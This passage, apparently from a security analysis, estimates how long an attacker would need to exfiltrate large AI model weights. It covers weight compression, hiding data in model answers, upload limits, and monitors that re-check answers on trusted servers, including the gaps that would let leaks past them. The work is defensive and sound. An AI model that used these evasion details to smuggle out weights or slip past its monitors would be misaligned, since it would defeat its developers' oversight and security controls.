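The smaller model still performed well. As a control, Brown and colleagues gave random weights the same further training, and the resulting model scored 25.6, no better than guessing. The repaired copies' knowledge therefore came from the compressed weights, not the repair data.

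Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14, and the MMLU score fell by 1.6 points. Neither correction changes T much. They also tested how well each copy predicted ordinary web text, and this measure shows more damage. The 1.15-bit copy's log loss was 3.69, against 3.28 for the original, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. The 2.03-bit copy had the same repair and was almost as good as the original (3.33), so the compression, rather than the repair, probably caused most of the damage. A copy can therefore do nearly as well as the original on MMLU but be noticeably worse at predicting text, the task the model was first trained for.

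The evidence for compression beyond 28-fold is much thinner. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression, or 0.1 bits per parameter, may be possible for Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. They base this on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and say they lacked the resources to fully evaluate the Llama 3 models. A small average difference is a good sign for a thief, but it doesn't establish that the copy is still useful, since a few badly damaged weights could matter more than many slightly damaged ones. This measure is also smaller for any model whose weights are small.

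The paper gives two different values for the point at which quality starts to drop quickly. The main text puts it at around 0.1 bits per parameter, whereas the caption to the results for the smallest model, Pythia-70m, puts it at 0.5 to 0.6 bits. The paper adds that the trend is less clear for the larger Pythia models. The 100-fold compression in the abstract means 0.16 bits, which is also well below 0.58 bits, the lowest level at which the paper reports MMLU scores. The main estimate of T uses 0.5 bits, but using 0.58 instead would raise the payload only from 112.5 to 130.5 gigabytes.

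### What the thief needs and will spend

How far a thief can compress a model, and so the value of c, depends on how good the copy has to be. A company that wants to sell a rival service needs a copy close to the original, and might find a 26 per cent loss on MMLU unacceptable. Someone who wants help with one dangerous task needs the copy to keep only that ability. MMLU scores are weak evidence of whether it would, or of how well a compressed model would handle the long coding tasks that K3.1 Pro's developers emphasise. Small errors could add up over the hundreds of steps in such tasks, so compression may harm performance on them more than it harms multiple-choice knowledge.

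The other factor is repair, because a thief who uses more computing after the theft can send fewer bits. Brown and colleagues used 1 billion tokens to repair the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 0.01 per cent of the 7 trillion used to train it. The larger model received a twentieth as many tokens, which probably explains much of its poorer result. The two experiments can't show whether larger models are easier to compress, because the models differed in both size and amount of repair.

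It is also unclear how these repair budgets scale with model size. The smaller model received two tokens for every three parameters, and the larger one received one token for every 140. For a model with 3 trillion parameters, these ratios give 2 trillion tokens and 21 billion tokens. Training on 2 trillion tokens would be a major run that many thieves couldn't afford, while training on 21 billion would cost about a hundredth as much. An estimate with a very low c should therefore state its repair budget, and an auditor should be suspicious of such an estimate if it also assumes a thief with few resources.

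AQLM, an established method designed for running compressed models efficiently, is a useful comparison for a thief who won't do much repair. In Brown and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, it matched their own method at about 3 bits (65.6 against 65.5) and nearly matched it at 2.26 bits. At 1.5 bits it scored 34.0, and on the smaller model it did no better than guessing at 1.15 bits. Compressing to 2 bits or more therefore doesn't require a method designed for theft, but compressing much further does.

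### How much information a parameter can hold

Studies of memory in language models give another check on the lower end. Li cites two: Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and Morris and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits. A particular model may hold less. If a model does hold 2 bits of facts per parameter, a copy at 1.15 bits per parameter can keep at most 58 per cent of them, and a copy at half a bit per parameter can keep at most 25 per cent.

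By the same reasoning, 160-fold compression looks doubtful as a way to obtain a full copy. At 0.1 bits per parameter, Llama-3-70B would shrink to 7 billion bits, or 875 megabytes. A model with 3.5 billion parameters could store that much factual knowledge at 2 bits per parameter. The compressed copy might still reason better than such a small model, but it could not hold all of the original's factual knowledge if the original was anywhere near its capacity.

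The payload could still be smaller than this suggests. Li distinguishes facts, which a model has to store one by one, from skills such as reasoning and following instructions, which newer models fit into fewer parameters. In Li's data, models of a given size did not get better at recalling obscure facts between 2023 and 2026, while their scores on reasoning tests rose sharply. A thief who mainly wants the skills could lose many of the facts and look them up elsewhere. The 2-bit figure is therefore evidence that a half-bit copy would be worse than the original, but weaker evidence that the copy would not be worth stealing.

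### Training weights to resist compression

If compression helps thieves, a developer could try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a further 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between rows of weights, to make them look more like random numbers. This made the weights 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They call the gain modest and noisy, though it was most consistent at the low numbers of bits a thief would use.

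T is proportional to the payload, so if a thief needs 3 to 10 per cent more bits for an equally good copy, T rises by the same percentage. For the compressed text profile, T rises from 187.5 days to between 193 and 206 days, and at the upper figure the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed falls from 83 to 81 per cent. For text and images, T is 3.7 days without the defence and about 3 to 9 hours longer with it. Even this small benefit is uncertain, because Brown and colleagues measured it through errors in the weights, not through the abilities of repaired copies. The benefit is also much smaller than the 8-fold difference between half a bit and 4 bits, and a developer could lengthen T by more with a slightly lower upload limit.

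### When the secret is small

All of these figures are for stealing the whole model. If the base model is public and only an addition to it is secret, the thief needs only the addition. One common addition is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts an existing model to a particular task or to an organisation's private data. Adapters often take up 10 to 200 megabytes.

Suppose a team of 20 people runs an open model with a private adapter on its own machines, and the model sends them 5 gigabytes a week, or about 0.7 gigabytes a day. If a thief could use all of that traffic, stealing a 10-megabyte adapter would take about 20 minutes and a 200-megabyte one about 7 hours. Although the team's traffic is very low, limiting uploads to that level would give hardly any protection because the adapter is so small.

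A smaller covert share would make the theft take longer, but Brown and colleagues' share of 0.0002 would be hard to justify here. It assumes that the attacker has 0.2 per cent of a public service's accounts, whereas a single account out of 20 is 5 per cent. If a tenth of that account's traffic can carry stolen data, the covert share is 0.005 and T is between 3 and 57 days. The organisation would be better off protecting the adapter as it would source code or a customer database, with access controls meant to stop the first copy from leaving.

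### A defensible range

For a full model stored at 4 bits per parameter, the evidence supports a range of 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter, with 1.5 as the central value. The table shows T for a model with 3 trillion parameters, using these values with Brown and colleagues' traffic figure and their covert share of 0.0002.

| Case | Bits per parameter | Payload | T, text | T, text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
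| Low | 0.5 | 188 GB | 313 days | 6 days |
| Central | 1.5 | 563 GB | 938 days | 18 days |
| High | 4 | 1,500 GB | 2,500 days | 49 days |

The high value assumes the thief takes the file as it is, and it should be 8 or 16 if the developer stores the weights at that precision. The low value assumes the thief accepts a visibly worse model and pays to repair it, and it is close to the lowest level at which Brown and colleagues found that a copy kept much of its knowledge. The central value of 1.5 is a judgement, not a measurement of what would happen to a model a thousand times larger than the ones tested. At 1.15 bits, the smaller Qwen2 model lost little after extensive repair, while at about 1.5 bits the larger one lost nearly half of its lead over guessing after very little repair.

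Values below half a bit per parameter should be used only in a stress test until someone shows that a large model still works when compressed that far. At 0.1 bits, the payload would be 37.5 gigabytes and T for text and images would be 1.2 days. If using that figure would change a security decision, the developer has good reason to test compressed copies of its own model, which an outsider cannot do.

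The central estimate of the payload is five times Brown and colleagues' 112.5 gigabytes because it assumes a larger model and milder compression. For an outsider who knows neither the parameter count nor the bits per parameter, the payload could be anything from 63 gigabytes (1 trillion parameters at half a bit) to 3 terabytes (6 trillion at 4 bits), a 48-fold range. A developer knows its own parameter count, which leaves only the 8-fold uncertainty in bits per parameter.

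## Estimating outgoing traffic: users, media and upload limits

A developer can measure its own outgoing traffic, but an outsider has to estimate it. One way is to multiply the number of users by the amount of data each receives. Another is to start from the number of tokens a company says it handles and work out how many bytes reach users. Doing both is useful because a mistaken assumption in one estimate often makes it disagree with the other.

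### Checking the text profile against a company total

For their text profile, Brown and colleagues multiplied 100 million daily users by 5,000 words received per user, which gives 500 billion words a day. They call this level of use "in the ballpark" of the actual average and cite a 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But in February 2024, Altman said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, a fifth of their total, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Generating About 100 Billion Words Per Day*. At six bytes a word (five letters and a space), Altman's figure comes to 0.6 terabytes a day instead of 3.

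The comparison doesn't show which input is wrong. If there were 100 million daily users, each received 1,000 words, and T for the text profile becomes five times longer, rising from 187.5 to 938 days for the compressed model. If each user received 5,000 words, there were only 20 million users, and the attacker's 200,000 accounts would be 1 per cent of them, well above the 0.2 per cent at which Brown and colleagues expect a defender to notice. Keeping to 0.2 per cent would leave the attacker 40,000 accounts, and T would again be five times longer.

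A factor of five is tolerable in an order-of-magnitude estimate. Traffic has also grown so much since 2024 that both totals are now too low for the largest providers.

### User and token figures for 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. By late September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in total (OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026)). Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in the year to October 2026, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The formula needs daily users, but these are weekly and monthly counts. Someone who opens an app twice a month counts as a monthly user, so multiplying monthly users by the amount an active user reads per day would greatly overestimate traffic.

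Counting messages avoids this problem. ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, according to TechRound, or about three for each weekly user. Assuming an average answer of 300 words, ChatGPT sent out 750 billion words a day, or 4.5 terabytes. That is more than Brown and colleagues' total, although each weekly user received under 1,000 words a day. The total would be 1.5 terabytes with 100-word answers and 15 terabytes with 1,000-word answers.

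Use per person isn't constant either. OpenAI found that people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, so multiplying a new user count by an old figure for use per person underestimates the total. Use also varies greatly between people. According to the Miami Herald, Altman said in June 2026 that OpenAI's heaviest user was consuming 100 billion tokens a month, a million times the worldwide average per person.

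For the second method, the most useful figures are for APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. Panto (2026), a vendor's blog and a weaker source, gives 15 billion for 2026. Google (2025) reported 7 billion a minute for its own models in late 2025. That figure had reached about 22 billion by July 2026, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and nearly 32 billion by October, according to Rijo. Google's total across all its products is larger, at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026 (Pichai, *I/O 2026*).

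### From tokens processed to bytes sent

Most of these tokens never leave the data centre, so they don't count towards T, which includes only the bytes sent. "Processed" tokens include everything the model reads, such as the user's question, attached documents and earlier turns of the conversation. They can also include reasoning that the model generates but the user never receives. The Decoder argues that Google's monthly total mostly reflects computing effort rather than real usage.

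Companies rarely publish the share of tokens that are output. Rinberg assumed half in a blog post and added that the true share was probably lower. One reader suggested a tenth, based on OpenRouter's figures.

The estimate also depends on how the server sends each token. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so it takes about 4.5 bytes as ordinary text. It takes only about 2 bytes if the server sends the token's number in the model's vocabulary, which is how Rinberg counted. The table uses a tenth and 4.5 bytes, except in the first row, where Altman's figure already covers only generated words.

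| Traffic | Reported figure | Tokens per day | Text sent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024 | 100 billion words generated a day | 0.13 trillion | 0.6 TB |
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 6 billion tokens a minute | 8.6 trillion | 3.9 TB |
| Google's API, late 2025 | 7 billion tokens a minute | 10 trillion | 4.5 TB |
| Google's API, October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion tokens a minute | 46 trillion | 21 TB |
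| All Google products, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | 105 trillion | 47 TB |

These conversions are rough. For Google's API in October 2026, assuming that a tenth of tokens are output at 2 bytes each gives 9 terabytes a day, while assuming that half are output at 4.5 bytes each gives 104 terabytes, an elevenfold range from a single published figure. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a December 2025 interview in which the speaker guessed that an AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day. At 4.5 bytes per token, that would be 45 terabytes, which is within the range but well above most of the figures in the table.

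For OpenAI, the 4.5 terabytes estimated from prompts covers ChatGPT, and the 3.9 terabytes estimated from tokens covers the API. The two estimates cover different traffic, so adding them gives about 8 terabytes a day in 2025. Altman's June 2026 average of 100,000 tokens per person a month can be used to check this total. It comes to about 27 trillion tokens a day for 8 billion people. The average can't include every company, because Google alone was processing 400,000 tokens per person a month. If it describes OpenAI, a tenth of the 27 trillion tokens is 12 terabytes of text a day, which is plausible after eight months of growth.

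A company-wide total is still too large for most estimates of T. It covers many data centres and many models, including small ones that would be less of a loss. An attacker inside one data centre can use only that site's traffic. If Google's 21 terabytes a day were spread evenly over ten sites, each would send about 2 terabytes, and T for an attacker confined to one site would be ten times longer than an estimate based on the company total. The company total applies only to an attacker who has compromised every site and can combine the pieces.

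### Why media dominate

All of this concerns text, which takes up very little space. The 5,000 words a day in Brown and colleagues' profiles come to 30 kilobytes. The table compares that with the other media in those profiles.

| Output per user per day | Size | Equivalent in days of text |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words of text | 30 KB | 1 |
| One image | 1.5 MB | 50 |
| 30 minutes of voice | 28.8 MB | 960 |
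| 30 minutes of video | 1,125 MB | 37,500 (about 103 years) |

Media can therefore dominate a service's traffic even if few people use them. If one user in 50 receives an image on a given day, images use as much bandwidth as everyone's text. Video uses that much if one user in 37,500 receives half an hour of it, which is fewer than 2,700 people on a service with 100 million users. An analyst should find out the traffic mix before refining the word count.

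Google's image figures suggest that an image-heavy mix is realistic. Pichai said in May 2026 that people had generated more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models. If that took about a year, it was 137 million images a day, or 205 terabytes at 1.5 megabytes each. This is over four times the 47 terabytes of text estimated for all Google products in the same month. Brown and colleagues' text-and-images profile has 100 million images a day. Its total is therefore about right for a company of Google's size, even though far fewer than half of Gemini users receive an image each day.

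### Keeping media away from the weights

If a provider generates media on separate machines, as Brown and colleagues suggest, the language model has to send them very little. For a picture, it can send an image server a 100-word description, which takes 600 bytes, 1/2,500 the size of the image. Speech works the same way. At 150 words a minute, half an hour is 4,500 words, or 27 kilobytes of text, about a thousandth the size of the audio.

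Brown and colleagues' estimates for the media profiles assume a fast internal connection between the two kinds of server. Moving the image model to another machine doesn't help if the language model's servers can still send it terabytes a day, because an attacker could send the weights by that route. The limit has to cover all data leaving the servers that hold the weights, including data sent to other machines in the same building. With that limit in place, the system's designers can choose the traffic mix that affects T.

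The separation protects only the language model. The image or video model still sits on a server with heavy outgoing traffic, so a thief could take its weights quickly. The design also doesn't suit a single model that produces every medium itself. Google introduced such a model, Gemini Omni, in May 2026. It is meant to create any kind of output from any kind of input, starting with video. The servers holding its weights have to send out video, so their upload limit has to be high enough to allow that.

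### How low an upload limit can go

An upload limit sets a minimum for T. The limit must be high enough to carry customers' traffic, or some customers will stop receiving answers.

A limit also has to cover the packet headers sent with the text of those answers. These contain addresses and other information, and typically add at least 40 bytes to each packet. A service that streams an answer one token at a time may send more header data than text. Greenblatt suggested reducing this overhead by sending about ten tokens at a time and grouping many users' answers into one message.

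The developer's own staff add traffic too. Pichai said Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, and that the amount had been doubling every few weeks. If a tenth of those tokens were output, they came to about 1.4 terabytes of text a day, as much as a copy of Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter. OpenAI has said that Codex, its coding agent, produces 99.8 per cent of weekly output tokens "across the company" (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*), which probably refers to use by its own employees. Greenblatt proposed moving heavy staff use into a neighbouring data centre with similar safeguards, so that it wouldn't count against the limit on traffic to the outside world.

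The upload limit rises as usage grows. Tokens processed through Google's API increased about 4.5-fold in a year. If outgoing text grew as fast and the limit rose to match, the shortest possible theft time for a model of constant size would fall from 100 days to 22. Agents read far more text than they send, so outgoing text may have grown more slowly than tokens processed, but an estimate of T based on last year's traffic still needs updating.

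### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt's 2024 proposal aimed to prevent a complete theft, not just delay it. If a model sends out less data over its working life than its weights contain, an attacker who used every outgoing bit still could not copy all the weights. Greenblatt thought this was possible for a company's best model, because if that model were generating far more tokens than it had been trained on, the company would usually do better to spend more on training a stronger one.

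In a worked example for a future GPT-6, Greenblatt assumed that GPT-4 takes up 10¹² bytes when compressed and that each generation has ten times as many parameters, which gives 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes, for GPT-6. To represent an obviously huge amount of use, the example supposed that the model writes a short, 100,000-token book for each of the 8 billion people on earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. If the provider can compress these tokens to 0.1 bits each, they take up 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

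The result depends heavily on compression. In a small experiment for the same proposal, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 would take further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights, and without compression, at 2 bytes per token, they would take up 1,600 terabytes.

Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could relatively cheaply stop anyone from taking the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. Greenblatt later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because models, particularly OpenAI's, were getting smaller and companies were spending more computing power on running them. Greenblatt's view shifted only to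 a limited extent because much of that extra computing goes into reasoning that users don't need to receive.

Later figures strengthen the doubt. OpenAI has not given the size of GPT-6, but Li's estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 is 2.35 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, about a fortieth of the 100 terabytes in the example. Use has also grown faster than expected. Altman's average of 100,000 tokens per person a month equals one of Greenblatt's books for everyone on earth every month, although it probably includes tokens read as well as written. That much text would take up four times as much space as GPT-5.5's estimated weights at 0.1 bits per token, and 43 times as much at 1 bit. The strong version of the proposal now looks unlikely to work for a mass-market model. Developers have begun to adopt the weaker version, which only needs to delay theft by a useful amount.

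### Compressing answers before they leave

A provider that compresses its answers can set a lower upload limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how far answers could be compressed. The table converts their compression ratios into the shortest possible theft time for a payload of 1 terabyte and a service that produces 1 terabyte of text a day. It assumes that the provider lowers its limit to match the compressed traffic and that the attacker uses the entire limit. If the provider compressed its answers without lowering the limit, the attacker would have more spare capacity.

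| Treatment of the answers | Compression ratio | Traffic per day | Shortest theft time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 GB | 1 day |
| Lossless, general model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 days |
| Lossless, model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 days |
| Short rewrite, then lossless | About 0.03 | 30 GB | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.004 to 0.0006 | 4 to 0.6 GB | 250 days to 4.6 years |

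The lossless method uses a small language model at both ends of the connection. The model predicts each next token, and the sender uses fewer bits for tokens the model rated likely. The test used Mistral-7B as the general model, and adding an adapter for the conversation's topic halved the size of the compressed text. In practice, the system has to infer the topic from the user's prompt. It identified the topic correctly only 55 per cent of the time, but the compression ratio was still 0.10 because even a wrong adapter did better than none.

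This is the best-supported gain in the table, since the user receives exactly the text that the large model wrote. But the machines that pack and unpack the answers must compute identical predictions, and small numerical differences between them can make the rest of an answer unreadable. The machine that unpacks the answers also needs its own copy of the small model outside the protected zone, so Greenblatt recommended using an open model or one whose theft would matter little.

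The ratios are measured against token numbers of about 2 bytes each. A provider that currently sends plain text, at 4.5 bytes per token, gains another factor of 2.25, which raises the 11 days to 25.

Rewriting changes the answer because the model first solves the problem at length, then restates the solution as briefly as it can. On competition mathematics, Rinberg and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.039 for one rewrite and 0.034 for the shortest of ten, so 26 to 29 days fits their results better than the 33 days from the rounded figure. They found that choosing the shortest version barely affected accuracy, but they didn't measure whether the text remained clear or complete. A customer who wants an explanation may find a terse solution much less useful.

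The largest gains come from a method modelled on the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model, Claude Opus, answers the questions, and Haiku revises its draft. The large model's servers can compute Haiku's questions themselves, so they only need to send out the ten answers, at one bit each. On problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model could solve, this method corrected 23 to 72 per cent of answers on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 12 problems.

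Those rates overstate what the ten bits contribute. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions, which requires no data from Opus. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 19 per cent of its failures this way, against 23 per cent with Opus's help. On programming problems, it corrected 36 per cent alone and 38 per cent with help. Opus also had access to the correct solutions when it replied, which it would not have in real use.

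The ratio of 0.0006 is especially misleading on its own, because it and the resulting theft time of 4.6 years come from a test in which the method didn't work. The method always sends ten bits, so the ratio is lowest where the answer it replaces is longest. The longest answers were on the competition mathematics benchmark, where Haiku corrected 7 per cent of its failures with Opus's help and 11 per cent without it.

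A real service would need a fallback for answers that the questions fail to fix, and the fallback would account for most of the traffic even if few answers needed it. Suppose ten bits are enough for half of all answers, at a ratio of 0.0006, and the provider sends the rest losslessly at 0.09. The average ratio is then 0.045, and the shortest theft time is 22 days. Even if the questions worked for nine answers in ten, the shortest theft time would rise only to 105 days. Improving the fallback would increase T more than shrinking the ten bits further.

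Lossless compression alone could still make a practical difference. The central payload for a 3-trillion-parameter model is 563 gigabytes. If a data centre sends a tenth of Google's API text, about 2 terabytes a day, and its upload limit is set at that level, an attacker who could use all the traffic would need 6.5 hours to send the payload. With topic-adapted compression and a limit lowered to match, the attacker would need 6.8 days, long enough for an incident-response team to act.

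## Estimating the usable share of traffic and the chance of detection

A developer can look up its model's size and measure its outgoing traffic, but it has to estimate how many accounts an attacker might control (N), what fraction of each answer could carry stolen data (s), and how likely its staff are to notice a theft on a given day (p). Brown and colleagues justify their values for all three in a few lines of an appendix. Newer experiments on checking answers give better evidence about s, and analysts can work out p from figures that incident-response firms publish, but there is still very little evidence for N.

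### Attacker-controlled accounts

Brown and colleagues expect a defender to notice if an attacker uses more than 200,000 fake accounts, which is 0.2 per cent of the 100 million daily users in their estimate. They cite no count of fake accounts on any service and no test of how quickly a provider detects them, so the 0.2 per cent is a guess.

The estimate also depends on whether the attacker is limited to a percentage of users or a fixed number of accounts. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. If a defender there would notice an attacker only at 0.2 per cent of users, the attacker could run 2.4 million accounts and have the same share of traffic as on a smaller service. If the limit is instead the work of creating and running accounts, the attacker might still have only 200,000. That is 0.017 per cent of OpenAI's users, and T would be 12 times longer than at 0.2 per cent.

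The cost of the answers gives a rough check that doesn't depend on N. With s at 0.1, the attacker's accounts have to receive ten times the payload in answers. For Brown and colleagues' 112.5 gigabytes, that is 1.125 terabytes of text, or about 250 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $2.5 million, whether they went to 2,000 accounts or 200,000. A state could afford that, but the spending would appear in the provider's billing records. Free accounts avoid the cost, but providers usually cap their usage.

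A provider could also test the 0.2 per cent figure directly by investigating accounts picked at random, in proportion to their traffic because a few heavily used accounts matter more than many idle ones. If it investigated 1,500 accounts and found no attacker, it could be 95 per cent confident that the attacker's share was below 0.2 per cent, assuming its investigators would recognise an attacker's account. Without such a test, an analyst should allow for a share ten times higher or lower than 0.2 per cent.

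### The hidden fraction

Brown and colleagues base the value of s on a narrow source, a 2020 study of text in which each word could carry up to 5 hidden bits. They count an average word as five characters of 8 bits, or 40 bits, so the fraction is 0.125, which they give as "roughly 0.1". Their traffic figures also count the space after each word, which makes 48 bits. Dividing 5 by 48 gives 0.104, which also rounds to 0.1, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the rounded value.

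The 5 bits are a maximum from research that is older than today's chatbots, and they don't account for a defender who checks the answers. Brown and colleagues apply the same fraction to images, sound and video, though they say these might carry more. This is the weakest step, because images make up 98 per cent of the bits in the text-and-images profile. If the fraction for images were 0.2, T for that profile would be about half as long, and we can't determine the image fraction from a study of text.

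The fraction s also depends on how the provider encodes its text. Five hidden bits per word is 3.75 bits per token. Ordinary text takes about 36 bits per token, so s is about 0.10. If the provider sends each token as a 16-bit number, s rises to 0.23. With the best lossless compression described earlier, an answer with no hidden data takes only about 1.4 bits per token, which is less than the 3.75 bits of hidden data. An analyst who lowers the traffic figure to allow for compression but leaves s at 0.1 will therefore overestimate T. Hidden bits per token are a safer unit, for the same reason that bits per parameter are safer than a compression ratio.

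### Checking answers on a trusted server

A provider can reduce s by checking whether its model produced the outgoing answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Another server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues propose a system in which a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server then re-runs a random sample of them on a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. Checking takes less compute than answering, because a model can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput of checking at three to five times that of generation for short texts.

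Tiny rounding differences between the two servers sometimes change which token is chosen, so the checker has to accept more than one token at some positions. An attacker can leak data without failing the check only by choosing among these accepted tokens. Rinberg and colleagues count the acceptable tokens at each position and convert the count into bits, which gives an upper limit on how much can leak, whatever method the attacker uses. They expect real leaks to be well below this limit.

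The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. The 0.5 per cent ceiling for the largest model is a share of the roughly 16 bits needed to identify any token in its vocabulary, or about 0.08 bits per token.

The slowdown of over 200 times is relative to an attacker who could use every bit. Multiplying a T that already assumes s = 0.1 by 200 would count part of the restriction twice. In ordinary text at 36 bits per token, 0.08 bits is an s of 0.0022, 45 times lower than 0.1. That would raise T for Brown and colleagues' compressed text profile from 187.5 days to about 23 years.

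Rinberg and colleagues tested the check only on text, which makes up 2 per cent of the traffic in the text-and-images profile. If s stayed at 0.1 for the images, checking every word would lengthen T by only about 2 per cent. A provider that relies on answer checking therefore also has to keep images, sound and video off the servers that hold the weights, or develop a similar check for them.

The ceiling may be higher on a commercial service. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5 per cent of positions, compared with only 0.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines. They didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers in which a small model drafts text for the large one, but they note that some versions could allow larger leaks. The ceiling could be lower, though, if the provider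 kept the seed secret from the attacker. Their simplified estimate for that case is about 0.02 bits per token, which would slow the theft 800-fold.

### What the check takes on trust

The attacker in this scenario already controls the inference server, so the ceiling depends on the attacker being unable to compromise other parts of the system.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The log contains every outgoing answer exactly as sent | The ceiling doesn't apply to the missing or altered answers |
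| The attacker can't predict or influence which answers are checked | The unchecked answers can carry far more data |
| The checking server is honest and can't leak the weights itself | Passing the check proves nothing, or the checking server becomes the way out |
| The attacker can't choose the random numbers | Many leaks look the same as normal variation |
| Data leaves only in answers, each matched to a logged request | Other routes are as fast as they were before |

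Even small gaps in the log would greatly reduce the slowdown. If 1 per cent of outgoing traffic escaped the log and an attacker could use all of it, the covert share would be about 0.015 instead of 0.005, and the slowdown would fall from 200-fold to 67-fold. If 5 per cent escaped, the slowdown would be 18-fold. An auditor may therefore learn more from comparing the log with the bytes that crossed the network boundary than from re-examining the statistics behind the 0.5 per cent figure.

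Rinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to make the assumptions hold, such as having separate teams run several checking servers and keeping cryptographic records that would reveal any tampering with the log. The checking server only has to report a verdict, so its upload limit can be very low.

### Two versions of the false-positive rate

A check is practical only if it rarely flags harmless answers. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or one in 100, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. The lower figure is probably intended, because the paper's plots show the rate as a percentage.

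Both figures are rates per token. In an answer of 300 tokens, a rate of one in 100 would produce about three false flags, and 95 per cent of harmless answers would contain at least one. At one in 10,000, about 3 per cent would. Rinberg and colleagues assume 1 terabyte of text a day and 2 kilobytes per message, which implies 500 million messages a day, and 3 per cent of those is 15 million. Even at the lower rate, nobody could investigate every answer with a flagged token if the provider checked all its traffic.

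The rate also covers only the tokens that the checker classes as dangerous. The headline result allows up to 0.5 per cent of tokens to fall in a middle class, called suspicious, so an ordinary 300-token answer could have one or two of these.

### How many answers to check

A provider can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. Suppose that 1 per cent of messages carry stolen data. A random message is harmless with probability 0.99, and n random messages are all harmless with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability drops below 1 per cent at 459 messages, so a sample of 460, the number Rinberg and colleagues give, has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one malicious message. For the same chance of including at least 100, the provider must check 12,460.

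The number of checks needed depends on how common the malicious messages are, and hardly at all on the size of the service. If the service handled 500 million messages, 460 checks would cover about one in a million. If one message in 100,000 were malicious, the provider would need about 460,000 checks.

Including a malicious answer in the sample is easier than recognising it. A sample of 460 answers would contain four or five malicious ones, along with about 14 harmless ones wrongly flagged, assuming one false flag per 10,000 tokens. If the check recognised only one malicious answer in ten, the provider would need to check about 4,600 answers to be 99 per cent sure of recognising one.

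The same arithmetic can be used to calculate p instead of guessing it. If an attacker's accounts receive 0.2 per cent of all answers and the provider checks 460 answers a day, the chance of checking at least one of the attacker's answers is 60 per cent a day. If the check recognised a leak in one in 100 of the attacker's answers that were checked, p would be about 0.9 per cent, still nine times the 0.1 per cent used by Brown and colleagues. Their value is therefore hard to reconcile with even a modest checking programme, unless the check almost never recognises a leak.

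### Combining evidence across answers

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and let each provider decide how many bad scores should raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues give a rule for deciding this in their October 2026 paper. Providers need such a rule because honest servers also produce mismatches. In the paper's tests, between 41 and 87 per cent of harmless answers contained at least one token that the trusted server would not have picked.

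The monitor sorts mismatches into seven overlapping levels by how hard they are to explain as rounding error. It first estimates from harmless answers how often each level occurs. It then keeps a running score, which starts at 1, rises when mismatches are more frequent than expected, and falls during uneventful answers. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is provably at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. Half of that 1 per cent allows for chance error in the learning stage, and the other half allows for chance error afterwards.

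The guarantee holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software are the same as during the learning stage, and the server was clean at that time. A provider that updates its software or gains a new kind of customer may have to repeat the learning stage.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models against an attacker who doesn't know the seed and a stronger one who does. For each setting they drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers. The attacker without the seed leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the monitor caught every stream. The attacker with the seed leaked more slowly, at three rates for each model.

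| Model | Seed unknown: median answers before the alarm | Seed known: bits leaked per token | Seed known: streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.007, 0.018, 0.036 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
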